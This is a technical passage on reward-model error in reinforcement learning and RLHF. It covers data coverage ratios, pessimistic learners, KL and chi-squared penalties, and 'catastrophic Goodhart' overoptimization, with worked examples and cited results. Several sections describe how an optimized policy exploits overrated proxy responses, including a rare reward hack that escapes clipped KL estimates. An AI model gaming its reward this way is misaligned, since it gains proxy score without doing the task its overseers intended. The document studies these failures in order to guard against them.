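$$\mathrm{Reg}(\hat\pi)\ \le\ \frac{\sqrt{1+\chi^2(d^{\hat\pi}\|\mu)}+\sqrt{1+\chi^2(d^{\pi^*}\|\mu)}}{1-\gamma}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_\mu[e^2]}+\varepsilon_{\mathrm{opt}}.$$

In 2010, Farahmand, Munos and Szepesvári showed in *Error Propagation for Approximate Policy and Value Iteration* that when the errors are in value functions, the performance loss depends on an expected squared density ratio.

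The quantity $1+\chi^2$ is also the average of $d^\pi/\mu$ over the policy's own visits, so it can't exceed $C(\pi)$ and may be far smaller. Take a policy that spends 0.001 of its time in a pair that makes up one millionth of the data and otherwise behaves like the data. Its coverage ratio is 1,000, but $1+\chi^2$ is only about 2, so the bound multiplies the root-mean-square error by about 1.4. The squared version therefore grows much less when a policy briefly visits pairs that are rare in the data. However, it is only useful if the mean squared error is small, and a few large errors can make the mean squared error large even if the mean absolute error is tiny.

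In the A/B example, the excursion isn't brief. The error doesn't depend on the action, so we can compute $\chi^2$ over states alone. This makes $\sqrt{1+\chi^2}$ about 31.3 for $\pi_B$ and 1.0 for $\pi_A$. The root-mean-square error is $\sqrt{0.001}\approx 0.0316$, and the bound is about 102. This is slightly worse than 99.1 because the formula also includes a term for $\pi_A$, even though $\pi_A$ never visits the state with the error.

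Most of that contribution to the bound disappears if we use the fact that constant errors cancel. We subtract the mean error under $\mu$ from $e$ before applying Cauchy–Schwarz. The centered error averages to zero under $\mu$, so we can replace the factor $d^\pi/\mu$ with $d^\pi/\mu-1$. The bound then contains $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ instead of $\sqrt{1+\chi^2}$, and the standard deviation of the error instead of its root mean square. In the example, the bound drops to 99.0.

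*Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim et al., 2026) uses the same technique for one-step problems such as choosing a response to a prompt. It centers the error separately for each prompt, because adding a constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt does not change their ranking. For a policy that gives one fixed response to each prompt, $1+\chi^2$ is the average over prompts of $1/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the probability of that response under the model that produced the data. If the root-mean-square centered error is at most $\gamma_N$ (unrelated to the discount factor), the policy that picks the highest-scoring response has regret at most $2\sqrt{C-1}\,\gamma_N$. Here $C$ has to cover every response that some candidate reward function would rank first. A pessimistic learner, which penalizes poorly covered responses, has the same bound with $C$ computed for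 the optimal responses alone.

These two values of $C$ may be very different. Suppose the model that generated the data gives the best response to each prompt a probability of 1/5, but some candidate reward function prefers a response that has a probability of only 1/10,000 under that model. With a root-mean-square error of 0.05, the bound is 0.2 for the pessimistic learner and about 10 for the other learner. The second bound is useless if rewards lie between 0 and 1, because the loss then cannot exceed 1.

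*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) also measures coverage by chi-squared divergence. It analyzes a method that samples several responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. If the divergence is finite, the reference model gives nonzero probability to every response that an optimal policy could give.

### Coverage of the trained policy and of the optimal one

The bound treats $C(\hat\pi)$ and $C(\pi^*)$ alike, but they fail for different reasons. As the original decomposition showed, only overestimates can hurt under $d^{\hat\pi}$, and only underestimates under $d^{\pi^*}$. Write $e^+$ for the overestimates, with zero wherever the proxy is too low, and $e^-$ for the size of the underestimates. Then

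$$\mathrm{Reg}(\hat\pi)\ \le\ \frac{C(\hat\pi)\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[e^+]+C(\pi^*)\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[e^-]}{1-\gamma}+\varepsilon_{\mathrm{opt}}.$$

In the example there are no underestimates, and the bound is 99 rather than 99.1.

The true reward and the dynamics determine $\pi^*$ independently of the reward model, so a designer can work on the coverage of $\pi^*$ before training, for instance by collecting demonstrations from people who are good at the task. If a fraction $p$ of the data comes from $\pi^*$, then $\mu\ge p\,d^{\pi^*}$ at every pair and $C(\pi^*)\le 1/p$. With $p=0.05$, the ratio is at most 20. Suboptimal demonstrations can also be useful, because the derivation works for any comparison policy in place of $\pi^*$ and then limits how far $\hat\pi$ can fall short of that policy.

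No such preparation works for $\hat\pi$, because $\hat\pi$ depends on the errors in the reward model. An error of size $x$ at a state-action pair with share $\mu$ of the training data adds only $\mu x^2$ to the regression loss, so large errors can remain where data are scarce. If those errors are overestimates, optimization can favor the poorly covered pairs, which makes $C(\hat\pi)$ large. In the example, the error affects only one step in a thousand in the training data, so correcting it barely reduces the loss, but $\hat\pi$ spends 99% of its time there.

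Labeling behavior sampled from the trained policy $\hat\pi$ improves the data's coverage of that policy. If a tenth of the combined data comes from $\hat\pi$, the ratio of its occupancy measure to the data distribution is at most 10. But refitting the reward and retraining may produce a different policy with a different ratio, so the designer has to check again.

### Covering every policy or only one

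The simplest way to deal with an unknown $\hat\pi$ is to require one bound on $C(\pi)$ that holds for all policies. This condition, called all-policy coverage, is the older of the two. *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Jiang, 2019) credits the original definition to Munos's 2003 paper and gives a simplified one, which requires every state-action distribution that some policy can produce after some number of steps to be at most $C$ times $\mu$. The condition includes all policies because the algorithms in that literature pass through a sequence of intermediate policies, and errors in the values of any of them may carry over to the final one.

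*Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (2020) illustrates how severe the requirement is with a choice between two actions, one good and common in the data, the other bad and rare. Learning to choose the good action should be easy, yet the policy that always takes the bad one makes the all-policy ratio very large. Our example has the same structure if the proxy is correct, and its all-policy ratio is still 990 even though there is no error to exploit.

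Spreading the data evenly doesn't necessarily help. If the data are uniform and some policy can concentrate on one state-action pair, the ratio of the policy's occupancy to the data's probability at that pair is the total number of pairs. Che (2025) points out in *A Tutorial* that in the board game Go, almost every pair is reachable under some policy, so covering them all with uniform data takes an enormous dataset.

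A large number of states need not mean a large ratio, however. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning*, define coverability as the smallest all-policy ratio that any data distribution could achieve. With discounted occupancy measures we can compute it directly. A ratio of $C$ for every policy requires $\mu(s,a)\ge d^\pi(s,a)/C$ for all $\pi$, and since $\mu$ sums to 1,

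$$C\ \ge\ \sum_{s,a}\max_\pi d^\pi(s,a).$$

Choosing $\mu$ in proportion to these maxima achieves equality. In the A/B example the sum is $0.01+0.01+0.99+0.99=2$, which is the ratio for an equal mixture of $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$. The sum cannot exceed the number of pairs, and Xie and colleagues describe problems where it is far smaller. For example, a video game may have a huge number of possible screens, but if a few hidden states generate all of them, coverability depends only on the number of hidden states.

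Single-policy coverage requires only that $C(\pi^*)$ be finite and reasonably small. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) defines both versions and notes that the ratio for the optimal policy is often much smaller than the maximum over all policies. *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) likewise calls the single-policy condition "a much weaker assumption". In our example, the two ratios are 1.001 and 990. But the weaker condition doesn't protect an ordinary optimizer, which chooses B even though the data cover $\pi_A$ extremely well. To benefit from it, the learner must avoid poorly covered choices.

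### What no algorithm can do without coverage

A cautious algorithm can avoid a large $C(\hat\pi)$, but no algorithm can make up for missing coverage of $\pi^*$. Suppose the data in the example contain no visits to B, where the true reward could be either 0 or 1. The data are the same in both cases. A policy that chooses $b$ with probability $q$ has regret $49.5q$ in the first case and $49.5(1-q)$ in the second. Whatever $q$ is, one of these regrets is at least 24.75, and more data without visits to B won't reduce this bound. More generally, Steier states that if the ratio for the target policy is infinite, consistent policy improvement is impossible without further assumptions.

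Chen and Jiang regard missing data as the trivial case and prove a lower bound that holds even when the learner chooses the data distribution or explores interactively. The task is a tree in which each action leads to a different branch and only the leaves give rewards. Every leaf gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2, except one, which does so with probability $1/2+\epsilon$. Finding that leaf takes a number of samples proportional to the number of leaves divided by $\epsilon^2$, because samples from one leaf don't help to locate the better one among the rest. With ten actions and six levels, there are a million leaves. Under any data distribution, at least one leaf gets no more than a millionth of the data, and it could be the better one.

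This result is about learning a policy from scratch, but it applies directly to reward learning because all the trees share the same known transitions and differ only in the rewards at the leaves. Coverage is therefore necessary even when the dynamics are known perfectly. The number of leaves grows exponentially with depth, which is one reason coverage is harder to achieve in long tasks.

These worst-case results rule out a guarantee that holds for every reward consistent with the data, but a particular proxy may still be accurate where the data has no coverage.

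Coverage of the optimal policy can also be sufficient for a pessimistic learner. The bound that Lee and colleagues prove for one-step problems requires coverage of only the optimal responses, and Che lists a multi-step case in which rewards and transition probabilities are linear in known features. Under weaker assumptions about the value functions, such coverage may not be sufficient. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that a bounded coverage ratio isn't enough to evaluate even one fixed policy with a reasonable number of samples if the learner knows only that the correct value function is somewhere in its class. That result concerns the estimation of long-run values and doesn't affect the bounds here, which assume that the designer has already measured the error of the reward itself.

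### Whether anyone can know the ratio

The bound contains two ratios, and the designer has the policy for only one of them, the trained policy $\hat\pi$. After training, the designer can run $\hat\pi$, at least in a simulator, and compare the states it visits and the actions it takes with those in the training data. This is easier for language models. If the comparison data came from a reference model on the same prompts, the ratio for a response is its probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the reference model, and the designer can compute both. Averaging this ratio over the trained model's responses estimates $1+\chi^2$. The estimate can be far too low if a few rare responses have enormous ratios, and the designer can't be certain of the maximum ratio from a finite sample.

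The problem is more basic for $\pi^*$, because a designer who knew the optimal policy would not need to learn a reward. *Exploiting Action Impact Regularity and Exogenous State Variables for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wright and White, 2021) argues that people often use offline learning to find much better policies than the ones that produced the data, and that it is difficult even to check whether the data cover an unknown optimum. Ko and colleagues assume that an upper bound on the ratio is known.

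As a partial remedy, Steier recommends estimating stand-ins for coverage, such as density ratios, and not deploying the policy when they look poor. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) offers another. It replaces the unknown optimal occupancy measure with a reference distribution that the designer can compute from the available data, and its coverage coefficient measures how much is lost by this replacement. This makes the labeling problem computable, but the coefficient still depends on the optimal policy, so someone has to supply knowledge of the task, for example that skilled people produced part of the data.

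### Linear rewards and feature directions

So far, we have assumed no relationship between the errors at different state-action pairs. But reward models generalize, and if they do so in a known way, the training data doesn't need to cover every pair. Let each pair have a feature vector $\phi(s,a)$, a list of measurements such as speed and queue length, and let both rewards be weighted sums of these features. With true weights $\theta$ and proxy weights $\hat\theta$, the error is $e=w\cdot\phi$, where $w=\hat\theta-\theta$.

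The inner-product term then depends on a policy only through its average features, $\psi(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[\phi]$:

$$\langle d^{\hat\pi}-d^{\pi^*},e\rangle=w\cdot v,\qquad v=\psi(\hat\pi)-\psi(\pi^*).$$

Let $\Sigma=\mathbb{E}_\mu[\phi\phi^\top]$ be the matrix of average products of features in the data. The mean squared error is exactly $w^\top\Sigma w$. If $\Sigma$ is invertible, a weighted form of Cauchy–Schwarz gives

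$$\mathrm{Reg}(\hat\pi)\ \le\ \frac{\sqrt{v^\top\Sigma^{-1}v}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_\mu[e^2]}}{1-\gamma}+\varepsilon_{\mathrm{opt}}.$$

The first square root is large when the two policies differ in a direction of feature space along which the data hardly vary. Che expresses feature coverage as a lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma$, which measures how well the data cover the least-covered direction. If that eigenvalue is at least $\sigma$ and no feature vector is longer than 1, the square root is at most $2/\sqrt\sigma$ for every pair of policies.

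Suppose a driving state has two features, speed and queue length. Half of the training data show free-flowing traffic with no queue, (1, 0), and the other half show a jam, (0, 1). A blocked on-ramp, with fast traffic on the highway and a long queue beside it, has features (1, 1) and never occurs in the data, so its coverage ratio is infinite. But the data cover both feature directions, so for a linear reward the error there is the sum of the errors in the two observed situations, which is at most twice the root-mean-square error on the data.

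A dataset of similar answers may not cover every feature direction. For example, length and useful content might be equal on some scale in every rated answer, so that the feature vectors are (1, 1), (2, 2) and so on. A proxy that rewards length alone fits these data perfectly even if the true reward depends on content alone. Optimizing the proxy can then produce a long, empty answer with features (10, 0), which scores 10 on the proxy and 0 on the true reward. Rating more answers with equal length and content would not reveal the error. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling* similarly concludes that if the data pool doesn't cover a feature direction that the optimal policy uses, the labels alone can't recover it, regardless of which rewards are chosen for labeling.

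The feature version replaces an assumption about the data with one about the reward. In the traffic example, the true reward might penalize the product of speed and queue length, because fast traffic beside a long queue indicates a blocked ramp. That product is zero in both observed situations, so a linear model could fit every observation exactly and still miss the entire penalty at the on-ramp.

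## Keeping the policy near the training distribution

To control the trained policy's coverage ratio, the designer has to change the training objective so that it no longer rewards high proxy scores far from the training data. Collecting better data before training doesn't control this ratio.

### Assuming the worst about the reward

Pessimism means judging each policy by the worst reward function that the data don't rule out. Let $\mathcal U$ be the set of reward functions consistent with the data, and suppose it contains the true reward $R$. The pessimistic policy $\hat\pi$ maximizes $\min_{r\in\mathcal U}J_r(\pi)$. Its regret then depends only on how well the data cover $\pi^*$, and the proof takes three lines:

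$$\begin{aligned}
J_R(\pi^*)-J_R(\hat\pi)\ &\le\ J_R(\pi^*)-\min_{r\in\mathcal U}J_r(\hat\pi)\\
&\le\ J_R(\pi^*)-\min_{r\in\mathcal U}J_r(\pi^*)\\
&=\ \max_{r\in\mathcal U}\frac{\langle d^{\pi^*},R-r\rangle}{1-\gamma}\ \le\ \frac{C(\pi^*)\,\max_{r\in\mathcal U}\mathbb{E}_\mu|R-r|}{1-\gamma}.
\end{aligned}$$

The first line holds because $R$ is in $\mathcal U$, so the worst case is no better than the truth. The second holds because no policy has a better worst case than $\hat\pi$, and it removes $\hat\pi$ from the bound. If $\mathcal U$ contains every reward whose average distance from the proxy is at most $\varepsilon$, then any two members are at most $2\varepsilon$ apart, and the bound is $2\varepsilon\,C(\pi^*)/(1-\gamma)$. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) proves this version for language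 models that stay within a fixed distance of the initial model.

In the A/B example with a thousandth of the data in B, the proxy's average error is 0.001, so let $\varepsilon=0.001$. The reward in B could then be anything from 0 to 2 per step. The worst-case return is 0 for $\pi_B$ and about 49.4 for $\pi_A$. The policy with the highest worst-case return copies the data by choosing $b$ in one run out of 990. Its regret is 0.05, within the bound of 0.2, while an ordinary optimizer of the same proxy has a regret of 49.5.

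These results depend on $\mathcal U$ containing the true reward. If the designer is overconfident and sets $\varepsilon=0.0004$, the worst-case return of $\pi_B$ rises to 59.4, and the pessimistic policy chooses B every time. The proof no longer applies, and the designer can't detect this from the data. Setting $\varepsilon$ too high is safer, but it keeps the policy closer to the data than necessary.

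### Preferences only fix differences

Human comparisons create a further difficulty for pessimism. In the usual model, the probability that a person prefers one trajectory (a whole run of states and actions) to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Adding 10 to the reward of every trajectory leaves these probabilities unchanged, so comparison data cannot rule out the shifted reward function. If $\mathcal U$ contains every such shift, every policy has a worst-case return of minus infinity, so all policies tie. If rewards must stay within fixed limits, a policy's worst case depends partly on how far each reward function can shift before it reaches a limit, which has nothing to do with the policy's quality.

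Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solve this with a reference policy. Their algorithm, FREEHAND, first finds the reward function that makes the observed preferences most likely. It then keeps every reward function that explains them nearly as well, and picks the policy that maximizes

$$\min_{r\in\mathcal U}\big[J_r(\pi)-J_r(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big].$$

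A constant shift cancels in the brackets. If the reference is the policy that generated one side of each comparison, the learned policy is also guaranteed to do at least as well as the reference, up to sampling error. This follows from the three-line proof with $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ in place of $\pi^*$, because the advantage of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ over itself is zero under every reward.

FREEHAND's regret bound shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of comparisons, and it requires the data to cover only the target policy. The theorem assumes that the true reward is in the class of functions the designer fits. The bound also includes a factor that grows as the preference curve flattens. When one trajectory is much better, people nearly always choose it, so it is hard to infer from their choices how much better it is. With the standard logistic curve and rewards between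 0 and 5, the factor is about 150, and the number of comparisons required grows with its square.

Feedback on whole trajectories also makes coverage harder. Zhan and colleagues construct problems where the coverage ratio is $C$ for each step but $C^H$ for whole trajectories of $H$ steps. A ratio of 2 per step can become about a million over 20 steps. They prove that with this kind of feedback, the worst-case regret stays above a constant no matter how many comparisons people make, even if the data cover single steps well and the true reward is a sum over steps.

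The max-min step is computationally hard in general, and the proposed practical version turns the constraint on rewards into a penalty. Language models are normally trained with a simpler penalty, which ignores the set of plausible rewards and measures how far the policy has moved.

### What a KL penalty guarantees

The usual penalty is $\beta$ times the policy's KL divergence from a reference model. If the reference model also produced the responses that people compared, this divergence measures the policy's distance from the training distribution. An inequality by Donsker and Varadhan relates the divergence to the reward error.

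Take the training distribution $\mu$ and reweight each pair by $e^{\lambda e}$, for some $\lambda>0$, so that overrated pairs become more likely. Call the result $\nu$. The divergence of any policy's occupancy measure from $\nu$ is at least zero, and writing it out gives

$$0\ \le\ \mathrm{KL}(d^\pi\|\nu)=\mathrm{KL}(d^\pi\|\mu)-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[e]+\log\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[e^{\lambda e}\big].$$

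Rearranged, this limits the proxy's average overestimate on the policy's own behavior:

$$\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[e]\ \le\ \frac{\mathrm{KL}(d^\pi\|\mu)+\log\mathbb{E}_\mu[e^{\lambda e}]}{\lambda}.$$

If the error under $\mu$ is Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, the logarithm equals $\lambda^2\sigma^2/2$. The best choice is $\lambda=\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}/\sigma$, and the bound becomes

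$$\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[e]\ \le\ \sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(d^\pi\|\mu)}.$$

This bound cannot be improved, because shifting a Gaussian by $m$ gives a divergence of exactly $m^2/2\sigma^2$. At 8 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms), the overestimate is at most $4\sigma$, even though a policy at that distance can make some responses thousands of times more likely. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, most training methods reached their best results at around 30 nats or more, and at 30 nats the bound is nearly $8\sigma$.

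For Gaussian errors, the penalty also removes the trained policy from the regret bound, as pessimism does. Measure returns as averages per step, so that the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ disappears. Since $\hat\pi$ maximizes the penalized proxy,

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\hat\pi)\ \le\ \Big[\mathbb{E}_{d^{\hat\pi}}[e]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(d^{\hat\pi}\|\mu)\Big]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(d^{\pi^*}\|\mu)-\mathbb{E}_{d^{\pi^*}}[e].$$

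The first bracket is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}$, which is at most $\sigma^2/(2\beta)$ for any value of the KL divergence. Choosing $\beta$ to minimize the bound on the total gives $2\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(d^{\pi^*}\|\mu)}$, where the only distance that appears is the optimal policy's distance from the data.

The argument's weak point is that it requires a bound on the average of $e^{\lambda e}$ under $\mu$, whereas regression controls the average squared error. A few enormous errors can make the exponential average huge or infinite while the squared error stays small.

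### Errors with heavy tails

Suppose the proxy is exact except on one response, which it overrates by $10^8$. The reference model gives this response with probability $10^{-16}$. The average error is $10^{-8}$ and the root-mean-square error is 1, and no dataset will ever contain the response. Now raise its probability to $10^{-4}$. The average proxy reward goes up by $10^4$. The KL divergence is

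$$10^{-4}\ln\!\big(10^{12}\big)-10^{-4}\approx 0.0027,$$

which is tiny by the standards of language model training. So if the designer caps the divergence at 0.003, the policy can gain 10,000 points of proxy reward while 9,999 responses in 10,000 stay as they were, and the true reward hardly moves.

A penalty works worse than a cap. Giving this response every time produces a KL divergence of only $\ln(10^{16})\approx 37$ nats but raises the proxy reward by $10^8$. With $\beta=1$, the best policy under the penalized proxy therefore gives almost no other response.

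Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this can happen whenever the reward has a heavy tail under the reference model, meaning that the probability of exceeding $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential $e^{-tx}$. Some policy then reaches any target reward, however high, with a KL divergence as small as we like. The proof generalizes the calculation above. Raising the total probability of rewards above some threshold $t$ to $c/t$ increases the average reward by about $c$, and the resulting KL divergence is about $c/t$ times the logarithm of one over the original probability. Under a heavy tail that logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the divergence goes to zero as $t$ increases. If the true reward has a light tail, the improvement in true reward goes to zero along with the divergence. The policy's proxy reward can therefore grow without limit while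 the policy does no better than the model it started from. They call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

The result is different when the error has a light tail and is independent of the true reward. The best policy under a KL penalty reweights each response by $e^{\hat R/\beta}$, which equals $e^{R/\beta}$ times $e^{e/\beta}$. Because the error is independent of the true reward, the second factor doesn't change the distribution of true reward, and the first shifts it upward. Kwa and colleagues show that if the true reward has no upper limit, the policy's true reward grows without limit as the penalty weakens. They find the same difference between the two cases when they model optimization as keeping only responses with a proxy reward above a threshold and then raising the threshold.

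Independence matters as much as the tail. Suppose true quality follows a standard Gaussian, and the proxy is exact for every response except those of middling quality, between −1 and 1, where it has Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2. This proxy is unbiased at every level of quality, and its errors have light tails. But noise of that size produces very high scores far more often than real quality does, so as the threshold rises, nearly all the selected responses are middling ones. Their average quality never gets above 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but a Gaussian tail favors the upper end of the middling range, which pushes the limit to 1.)

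Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B-alpha, to see which case applies in practice. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens and 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The rewards looked roughly normally distributed, except for Starling's scores on random tokens, which were ambiguous. They also searched directly for token sequences with very high rewards. A policy that used the best sequence they found 1% of the time would move 13.35 nats from Llama and gain less than 0.03 in average reward. They found no sign of the extreme case in these models, although the search covered almost none of the possible sequences. Overoptimization still occurs with ordinary reward models, and Kwa and colleagues suspect this is because error and quality are not independent.

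Another objection to the theorem is that a language model with a limited context has finitely many possible outputs, so its reward is bounded and technically cannot have a heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this and say that a bounded reward function prevents catastrophic Goodhart. If all errors lie in a range of width $w$, the Donsker–Varadhan argument gives an overestimate of at most $w\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. For rewards and errors on a scale of 1, a KL budget of 0.0027 nats allows an overestimate of 0.04, which is harmless. But if $w$ is $10^8$, the same budget allows 3.7 million, so the bound has to be small to be useful. Clipping rewards can make it small, but can also introduce a new error. For example, a trading program with clipped profits has no reason to avoid a ruinous loss.

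### The chi-squared penalty

In the example with the overrated response, the chi-squared divergence, by contrast, rises from zero to $(10^{-4})^2/10^{-16}=10^8$ when the response's probability rises from $10^{-16}$ to $10^{-4}$. The squared-error bound on the overestimate is the root-mean-square error, which is 1, times $\sqrt{1+\chi^2}$. This is about $10^4$, which matches the policy's gain. With a coefficient of 1 on this divergence, the best policy raises the response's probability to only $5\times10^{-9}$ and gains half a point.

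The argument for the KL penalty works here without the Gaussian assumption. Let $\sigma$ be the root-mean-square error under $\mu$, whatever its distribution, and subtract $\beta(1+\chi^2(d^\pi\|\mu))$ from the proxy return. The trained policy's overestimate minus its penalty is at most $\sigma^2/4\beta$, and with the best $\beta$

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\hat\pi)\ \le\ 2\sigma\sqrt{1+\chi^2(d^{\pi^*}\|\mu)}.$$

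This bound has the same form as the one-step bound for a pessimistic learner, except that the error is centered. Choosing $\beta$ this well requires knowing how far the optimal policy is from the data, and the designer doesn't know that distance. A poor choice still gives a bound, but a looser one.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, turn this idea into a training method. Direct preference optimization (DPO) fits a language model to preference data without a separate reward model. Its implicit reward is $\log z$, where $z$ is the ratio of a response's probability under the new policy to its probability under the reference policy. Their variant replaces $\log z$ with $z+\log z$, a one-line change that adds a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty. They prove that its regret, like that of pessimism, depends on coverage of only the policy used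 for comparison, and that it falls in proportion to one over the square root of the number of preference pairs. The theorem requires a model class that can represent the best penalized policy, and its bound includes a factor that grows exponentially with the range of the rewards, for the same reason as in FREEHAND.

The two penalties differ most in how much they let the probability of a single response rise. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\beta=0.05$, the best policy under a KL penalty can make a response up to $e^{20}$ times as likely as before, or nearly 500 million times. Huang and colleagues show that adding the chi-squared term reduces this limit to about $1+1/\beta=21$, up to a constant factor. Lowering the KL limit to 21 without that term would require raising $\beta$ to about 0.33, but a penalty that strong also holds back improvements on responses that the data cover well.

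Even when training uses only a KL penalty, chi-squared divergence is useful for checking the result. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, bound the gap between a language model's measured proxy performance and its true performance. Part of the gap, which they call reward shift, arises because the reward model was trained on responses from older policies. They limit this part with the same squared-error bound as above, which requires the older data to cover everything the new policy does. They also split the multiplier $\sqrt{1+\chi^2}$ into a factor for new prompts and a factor for new responses. If these factors are 1.5 and 10, and the reward model is typically off by 0.05, the bound allows a gap of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is too large to be of much use.

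Their analysis also shows a weakness in how developers implement the penalty. Developers estimate the KL divergence from sampled responses and often clip extreme log-ratios to reduce noise. Tang and colleagues derive the clipping threshold that minimizes their bound. With 10,000 prompts, four responses to each and 95% confidence, this threshold clips the most extreme 4.4% of responses. Clipping is a sensible way to control noise, but a reward hack that appears once in 10,000 responses can fall entirely within the clipped 4.4%. In the heavy-tail example, the overrated response has a log-ratio of 27.6, so a threshold of 10 would cut its already negligible contribution to the penalty by almost two thirds.

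### Actions and occupancies

For a single response to a prompt, the policy's action distribution and its occupancy measure carry the same information. Over many steps, policies with similar action distributions can have very different occupancy measures, because small differences in behavior accumulate. Suppose that at each step a policy can move from a good state to a bad one that it can never leave. The base policy does so with probability 0.0001 per step, the new policy with probability 0.01, and $\gamma=0.99$. The share of time in the bad state rises from 1% to 50%. The average KL divergence between the two policies' action choices is only 0.018 nats per step, but the divergence between their occupancy measures is 1.6 nats.

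The KL divergence between two policies' occupancy measures is at most the effective horizon times their average action divergence, which is 1.8 in this case. This is because the occupancy measure describes only the last step of a run, and two policies are no easier to tell apart from the last step than from the whole run. Penalizing action divergence therefore does limit how far the occupancy measure can shift, but the penalty must be stronger for longer horizons.

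Laidlaw and colleagues, whose traffic simulator opened this report, penalize the occupancy measure directly. They assume that the proxy has a correlation $r>0$ with the true reward on the base policy's behavior. Express both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under the base policy. The proxy is then $r$ times the true reward plus $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times a remainder with mean 0 and variance 1. A new policy changes the average of the remainder by at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, where $\chi^2$ is the divergence between the two occupancy measures. Solving for the true reward gives their theorem:

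$$\text{true gain}\ \ge\ \frac1r\Big(\text{proxy gain}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big),$$

with both gains over the base policy in standard deviations. If the correlation is 0.9 and $\chi^2=1$, a proxy gain of one standard deviation guarantees a true gain of at least 0.63. At $\chi^2=9$ the same proxy gain guarantees nothing. They also prove that almost no penalty on action distributions can give a lower bound of this kind.

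An occupancy measure over a large state space is hard to compute, so they trained a second network to tell the new policy's state-action pairs from the base policy's. Its output estimates the ratio of the two occupancies, and they subtracted a penalty based on this estimate from the reward during training. They compared the penalties in simulators of traffic, a pandemic and insulin dosing, and in a small grid where a robot waters tomatoes. Each proxy was flawed; for example, the pandemic proxy omitted the political damage some decisions cause, and the insulin proxy put too much weight on the price of insulin. The table shows the median true reward over five runs, using occupancies of state-action pairs.

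| | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Insulin (thousands) | Tomato grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 |
| KL penalty on occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared penalty on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
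| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

Every penalty prevented the collapse. Penalizing occupancies instead of actions mattered most in the insulin task, where a slightly lower dose at each step leads to very different blood sugar over time. The action penalties did no better than the base policy, while the occupancy penalties came close to training on the true reward. In the pandemic task, even the better penalties achieved only a small part of the improvement possible with the true reward, presumably because good policies there differ greatly from the base policy. For language models, where only the choice of divergence matters, the chi-squared penalty scored 16.94 and the KL penalty 16.81, against 16.37 for the base model. These results use the best penalty strength in each case, which was found using the true reward that a designer normally lacks.

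### Robust regret

Pessimism optimizes a policy's worst-case value, which can make the policy too conservative. Wang and colleagues propose minimizing the worst-case regret instead. For each plausible reward, they measure how far a policy falls short of the best policy under that reward, then choose the policy whose largest shortfall is smallest.

Maximizing worst-case value and minimizing worst-case regret can produce different policies. Suppose two responses to one prompt have proxy scores of 1 and 0.6, and the true scores may differ from these by a total of 0.5. The policy with the best worst-case value gives each response half the time, regardless of which has the higher proxy score, because an adversary choosing the true scores can then lower the policy's value the least. The policy with the smallest worst-case regret gives the higher-scoring response 90% of the time. Wang and colleagues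 prove that the regret policy never earns less true reward than the value policy if the true reward ranks all responses in the same order as the proxy.

That condition fails in the cases that matter most here, where the proxy wrongly ranks a response first. In the A/B example with a thousandth of the data in B and $\varepsilon=0.001$, the reward in B may be anywhere from 0 to 2, and a policy that avoids B would have large regret if it were 2. The policy with the smallest worst-case regret therefore chooses B three times out of four. Its true regret is about 37, compared with 0.05 for the pessimistic policy. The general bound for worst-case value contains only the coverage of $\pi^*$, while the bound for worst-case regret contains the difference in occupancy between $\pi^*$ and every policy that some plausible reward would make optimal, divided by the data's share. When those policies are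 close together, their common part cancels and the regret version can have the better bound. In the example, one of those policies is $\pi_B$, and the ratio is 990.

In their experiments, though, the regret version did best. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on a learned proxy and scored it with a larger reward model that agreed with the proxy on 85.7% of comparisons. The method adds a bonus to responses with high proxy scores and low probability under the current policy, and it allows for more reward error as the policy drifts from the initial model.

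| Training method | Best score from the larger model | Proxy score at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case regret | 1.43 | 2.53 |
| GRPO (standard) | 1.27 | 2.80 |
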